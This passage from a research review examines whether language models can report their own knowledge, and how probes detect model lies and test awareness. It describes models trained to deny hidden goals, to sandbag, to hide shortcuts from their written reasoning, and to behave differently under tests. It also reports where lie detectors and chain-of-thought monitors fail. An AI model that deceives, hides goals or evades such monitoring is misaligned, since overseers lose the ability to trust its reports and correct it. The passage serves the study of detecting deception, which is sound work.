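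In people, there are some signs that the ability to judge what one knows is separate from the knowledge itself. Paynter and colleagues cite studies in which patients with Alzheimer's disease or impaired executive function were worse than healthy people at predicting what they would recognise. Equivalent evidence for a model would come from an intervention that lowers the gamma of its confidence ratings without making its answers less accurate.

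A self-report can be useful without meeting a strict definition of introspection, though. The human feeling of knowing comes largely from familiarity and from fragments that come to mind, and on Koriat's account it involves no special access to memory. It still predicts what people will recognise. A model's confidence could be just as useful for deciding when to trust an answer, even if it doesn't show that the model has inspected the fact itself.

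### The worth of a verbal report

Psychologists treat people's verbal reports with caution. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with plausible causes that had no effect on it. There are two reasons to trust a model's reports even less.

Models learn to describe mental states from text that people wrote. Writers express doubt about obscure battles and confidence about capital cities, so a model can learn to sound unsure in the right places without using any information about its own memory. A model that has only read exchanges in which people say "I know" and then succeed or fail has learned about those people's successes. Children also learn the phrase from other people, but they learn it while trying to answer, and someone can correct them when they say it and then fail, so it becomes connected to their own successes.

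A model's explanations of how it reached an answer have the same problem. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method people learn in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of the one they had traced.

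The other reason is that developers can change a model's reports without improving its access to what it reports. They can train it to sound more modest or to deny that it has feelings, and raters may reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. Training can also make reports more accurate, as the work on detecting injections shows. So "I'm not sure" may mean different things in two versions of the same model.

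*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training mistake that made a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it took. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, so anyone judging it by its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

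The earlier examples of unmentioned hints showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Google's accident shows that training can make such omissions more common. A person may also stop admitting to shortcuts after being punished, but a developer can unintentionally change what a model tends to report across millions of conversations at once.

This also affects probes trained to detect shortcuts. If researchers label the training examples by what the model admits in its reasoning, many examples labeled "no shortcut" after a run like Google's would contain one. The probe would then learn to detect admissions instead of shortcuts, so the labels have to come from what the model did.

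## Judging claims that a model knows it is lying or being tested

Labels for lying are even harder to get than labels for shortcuts, because a model's output alone doesn't show whether it lied. A model that calls the sky green is lying only if it believes the sky is some other colour. It might instead believe the claim, or have learned to produce those words in reply to certain questions, with no belief either way.

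The difference between implicit and explicit knowledge matters for safety. If a model knowingly gives false answers, developers can't find out what it is doing by asking it. If it recognises safety tests and behaves well only during them, the tests are poor evidence of how it will treat real users. Researchers have used probes to support claims that a model knows its answer is false and that it knows it is being tested.

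### From truth probes to lie detectors

Collin Burns and colleagues reported in 2022 that their probe, trained without labels, stayed accurate even when a prompt led the model to answer wrongly. A year later, Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiment showed that the directions such probes find can affect whether a model calls a statement true. These results made it seem possible to catch a model in a lie. Levinstein and Herrmann disagreed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which reported the failures on negated sentences. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues dealt with negation by fitting two directions together, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether it is negated, and using only the first as the probe.

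Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Such a statement can be true if the model is mistaken. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence for the belief: the conversation contains clear evidence of the fact, such as the output of a program the model has just run; the model answers differently when nothing pushes it to lie; or its training required it to learn the fact. These practical conditions are less demanding than the standards for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed.

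In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The creators of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). Cooney and colleagues also describe testing lie detectors as circular, because anyone who shows that a model believes the opposite of its answer has already detected the lie by some other method. Researchers therefore test detectors only on lies they could already detect.

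### Truth or the expected answer

A truth probe can fail in a way that makes a model seem to have hidden or lost the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered rivals falsely every time. A probe fitted to detect the true bit in conversations with allies then had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked those conversations almost perfectly backwards.

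With allies, the true bit is also the answer the game calls for, so the probe could have learned either one. With rivals the two are opposites, and for any fixed set of scores

AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

The same probe therefore had an AUC of 0.994 for the answer the game called for. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, it recovered the true bit from the same hidden states with an AUC of 1.000. Training on both kinds helps separate the truth from the answer the game called for, but this probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. In versions where the model had to infer the bit, none of the models Jayabahu tried deceived reliably.

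Any truth probe fitted only on honest answers has the same ambiguity. Fitting a new probe for each version of a prompt or model creates another problem. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a newly fitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 with rivals, while a probe kept from another prompt had an AUC of 0.986. Both had a perfect AUC with allies. If a truth probe's score drops after a model is trained further, researchers should check whether an older probe shows the same drop before concluding that the model has learned to hide something.

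### The same denial from two models

Sometimes the transcript is enough to reveal a deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that recognised falsification in records of tasks carried out by Google's Gemini, with an AUC of 0.979. The probe read the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those records. The result therefore shows that a model can recognise falsification by reading the record, but it does not show what Gemini knew.

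Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out this explanation with versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models deny the same goal, but only one has it. Without the written reasoning, their transcripts look alike, so a text classifier cannot tell them apart. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995.

The two models have different weights, so their hidden states could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. But the probe was trained on more than 150,000 other transcripts, most of them artificial, in which the conversation itself shows whether the last statement is false. It was not trained to tell these two models apart.

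Across eight such models, the AUC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperforms on maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that this last model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it without context. Once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93. They may be right, but if a low score is taken to mean that the model has no such belief, no result could show that the probe is wrong. Their explanation therefore needs independent evidence, and they did cross-check this case with another method of reading hidden states.

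A simple output measure did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log-probability of the denial from that of the admission. This margin had a median AUC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so much of the information was also in the output scores. Training a model to deny its goal may mainly have moved the threshold for admitting it, much as a badly placed threshold made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every conclusion.

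### How many false alarms

Honest answers far outnumber lies in ordinary use, so a lie detector must raise very few false alarms. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold set as the paper described, the probe caught 73% of lies.

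| Test | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe, as first reported | At least 96% | 1% |
| Apollo's probe, after the correction | 73% | 1% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 57% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 19% | 1% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, a hidden goal of promoting one company | 94% | 2% |

The tests differ too much for their results to rank the probes, but they show that AUC is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. If the scores in *AgentDecept* had followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.979 would have caught 79% of cases with 2% false alarms and 71% with 1%. The probe actually caught 57% and 19%.

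Suppose 100 responses out of 100,000 contain a falsification, and the same rates apply. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe would flag 57 of the 100, along with 1,998 honest responses. At 1%, it would flag 19, along with 999 honest responses. Either way, more than 97% of the alarms would be false. A probe like this can help choose which responses to examine, but a single alarm is poor evidence that a model lied.

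Cooney and colleagues found that detectors which work on prompted lies often fail on trained ones. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and kept only training examples whose written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
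|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier using the margins on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained lies, which is close to guessing. But its AUC was 0.75, and under the bell-curve assumption the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Some of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests.

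Seven of the eight models in Hollinsworth's tests were also in Cooney's study, and AUC rose from 0.75 with Cooney's probes to about 0.91 with Hollinsworth's. This is a fairer comparison than the apparent rise from near chance to over 90%. The newer probes had far more training data and read several layers and many tokens at once. But the two studies also selected their test cases differently, so the change in probes may not explain all of the improvement.

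### Removing what the probe reads

None of these results shows that a model uses the information when it lies. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B does, using Bürger's truth direction. They gave the model simple statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

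The researchers broke the hidden states at layer 20 into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only two features made the top 16 on both lists. They then removed different groups of features and counted how many answers changed:

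| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% to 27% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The 27% figure required removing 54 features. Across five repetitions with 23 shared features, the average was 10.5%, compared with 5.9% for probe-only features. When the researchers chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. Shared features still had the larger effect, but the gap was much smaller than in the headline figures. The probe's score changed most when the researchers removed the probe-only features, so much of what the probe relies on has little effect on the answer. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the model does use some of what lies along that direction.

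Removing the shared features pushed answers towards "False" and did not make them more accurate. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so it had few "False" answers to change. But "True" answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% for "False" answers.

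These changes fit better with features that favour the answer "True", whatever the reason for giving it, than with features the model uses to work out the truth before saying the opposite. In the second case, weakening the model's evidence that a statement is true should have made it less likely to answer "False". By layer 20, about halfway through, the model may already have turned its estimate of the truth into a planned answer. The instruction to deceive also worked poorly, since the model still answered correctly 40% of the time, and those answers weren't lies.

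The study covers one model and one layer, and the model may have other routes for the same information. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments, removed the direction each probe used, and trained again. They found between 20 and nearly 100 usable directions, depending on the model. A better experiment on lying would first show that a model reliably gives the wrong answer when told to deceive and the right one otherwise. Changing its representation of the truth should then make the deceptive answer right and the honest answer wrong.

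### Awareness of a test

A model can detect a test only from its input. If researchers copied a real user's conversation word for word into a test, the model would compute the same hidden states in both cases, so no probe could distinguish the test from the real conversation. A probe can therefore show at most that a model represents its input as a test, rightly or wrongly.

Most tests contain clues that they are tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models and people transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 and people had 0.92. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away. A probe trained to separate tests from real requests may learn only such clues, and Noël's word-count check showed this risk.

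To rule out the text as the explanation for a probe's score, researchers need a comparison like the two identical denials. An experiment that Tim Hua and colleagues published in 2025 comes close. They trained a model on documents stating that a particular cue always means a test, and that the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) to its Python code only during tests. After further training, the model did add them more often in tests. The researchers then steered it with a direction computed from the model before any of this training, and it behaved as if it were in real use even when the cue was present. The next step would be to run a probe on the same prompt before and after the training. If the score rose only after training, the wording couldn't explain the increase, because it hadn't changed.

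Anthropic looked for similar representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. The model's 2025 system card, a safety report published at its release, describes features related to fake or suspicious content that grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is better evidence than a probe result because the intervention changed behaviour. But suppressing suspicion might make a model easier to lead into bad behaviour even if it doesn't know it is being tested. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same representations in conversations that the model takes to be real. If it behaves worse there too, awareness of tests isn't the explanation.

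Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes said openly that it was probably being tested. To support a claim about *unspoken* awareness, researchers would have to analyse the transcripts without such remarks and also ask the model directly, as with unmentioned hints. Even if it answers "no", the margin between "yes" and "no" may distinguish tests from real use as well as the probe does, so researchers should compare the two before claiming hidden awareness.

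### Unable, unwilling or playing a role

Researchers who study blindsight and amnesia generally assume that patients report sincerely and lack access to the information. Neither assumption is safe with a model. It may have access to the information and withhold it, or it may be playing a role that calls for a false answer.

One of Cooney's models shows how the comparison with patients can mislead. The researchers trained it to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. Its written reasoning stated that it knew the user was female and should deny it, whereas in a patient, success on the indirect test and failure on the direct one would be good evidence of implicit knowledge.

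Several observations can help tell inability from withholding:

| What researchers do | If the model can't report the fact | If it is withholding the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reason for hiding it | It still can't answer | It answers correctly |
| Make it choose between two answers many times | It is right about half the time | It may be right much less than half the time |
| Change who is asking | Little changes | It may tell some people and not others |
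| Read its reasoning | The fact doesn't appear | The fact may appear, along with a decision to hide it |

Psychologists also use forced choices to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 20 out of 40 two-option questions right, and has less than one chance in a hundred of getting 12 or fewer. A much lower score means the person is using the right answer to avoid it. Jayabahu's Gemma gave rivals the wrong bit every time, which it could do only by using the right one. This showed, without a probe, that the information was available. A low score doesn't prove an intention to hide anything, though. Villuri's 4B model had nothing to hide, but it ranked conclusions almost perfectly backwards when it had to answer with arbitrary letters. The test can also miss a careful liar, who could answer at random and score about 50%.

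Removing the reason for hiding a fact works best when researchers know the reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral attempts, then added a supposed answer key that gave a different answer. When the model switched to the key's answer, they counted its reply as a departure from what it believed. If training taught a model to hide a fact, researchers can try to reverse that training or write the first words of the model's answer. As with the first-token cue, these methods must not supply the fact. Cooney and colleagues consider an opening like "The answer is" fairly safe, but one that contains part of the answer may change what the model believes, and reversing the training may teach it the fact again.

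The distinction between unable and unwilling can be hard to apply when a model plays a role. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users, with a 2% false-alarm rate in both cases. The weights were the same, and only the description of the user differed. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. On that view its denial is sincere, even though the same model promotes Bird Labs to business customers. An audit that elicited only the free-plan character would miss the goal. Cooney and colleagues have a similar worry about prompts that ask for role-play, since a model that takes on a character's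 beliefs may not be lying when it states them.

For now, written reasoning is often the best evidence of withholding. In Cooney's study, another language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, better than any other detector, though it had an advantage because the researchers had trained the lying models on examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. This kind of evidence is also becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Cooney and colleagues work, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in model design, so it will probably keep growing. A model that can solve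 a hard problem without written reasoning may also be able to decide to deny something without it. Researchers would then have to rely on the model's behaviour and hidden states, but the detectors in Cooney's study that didn't read the reasoning had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies.
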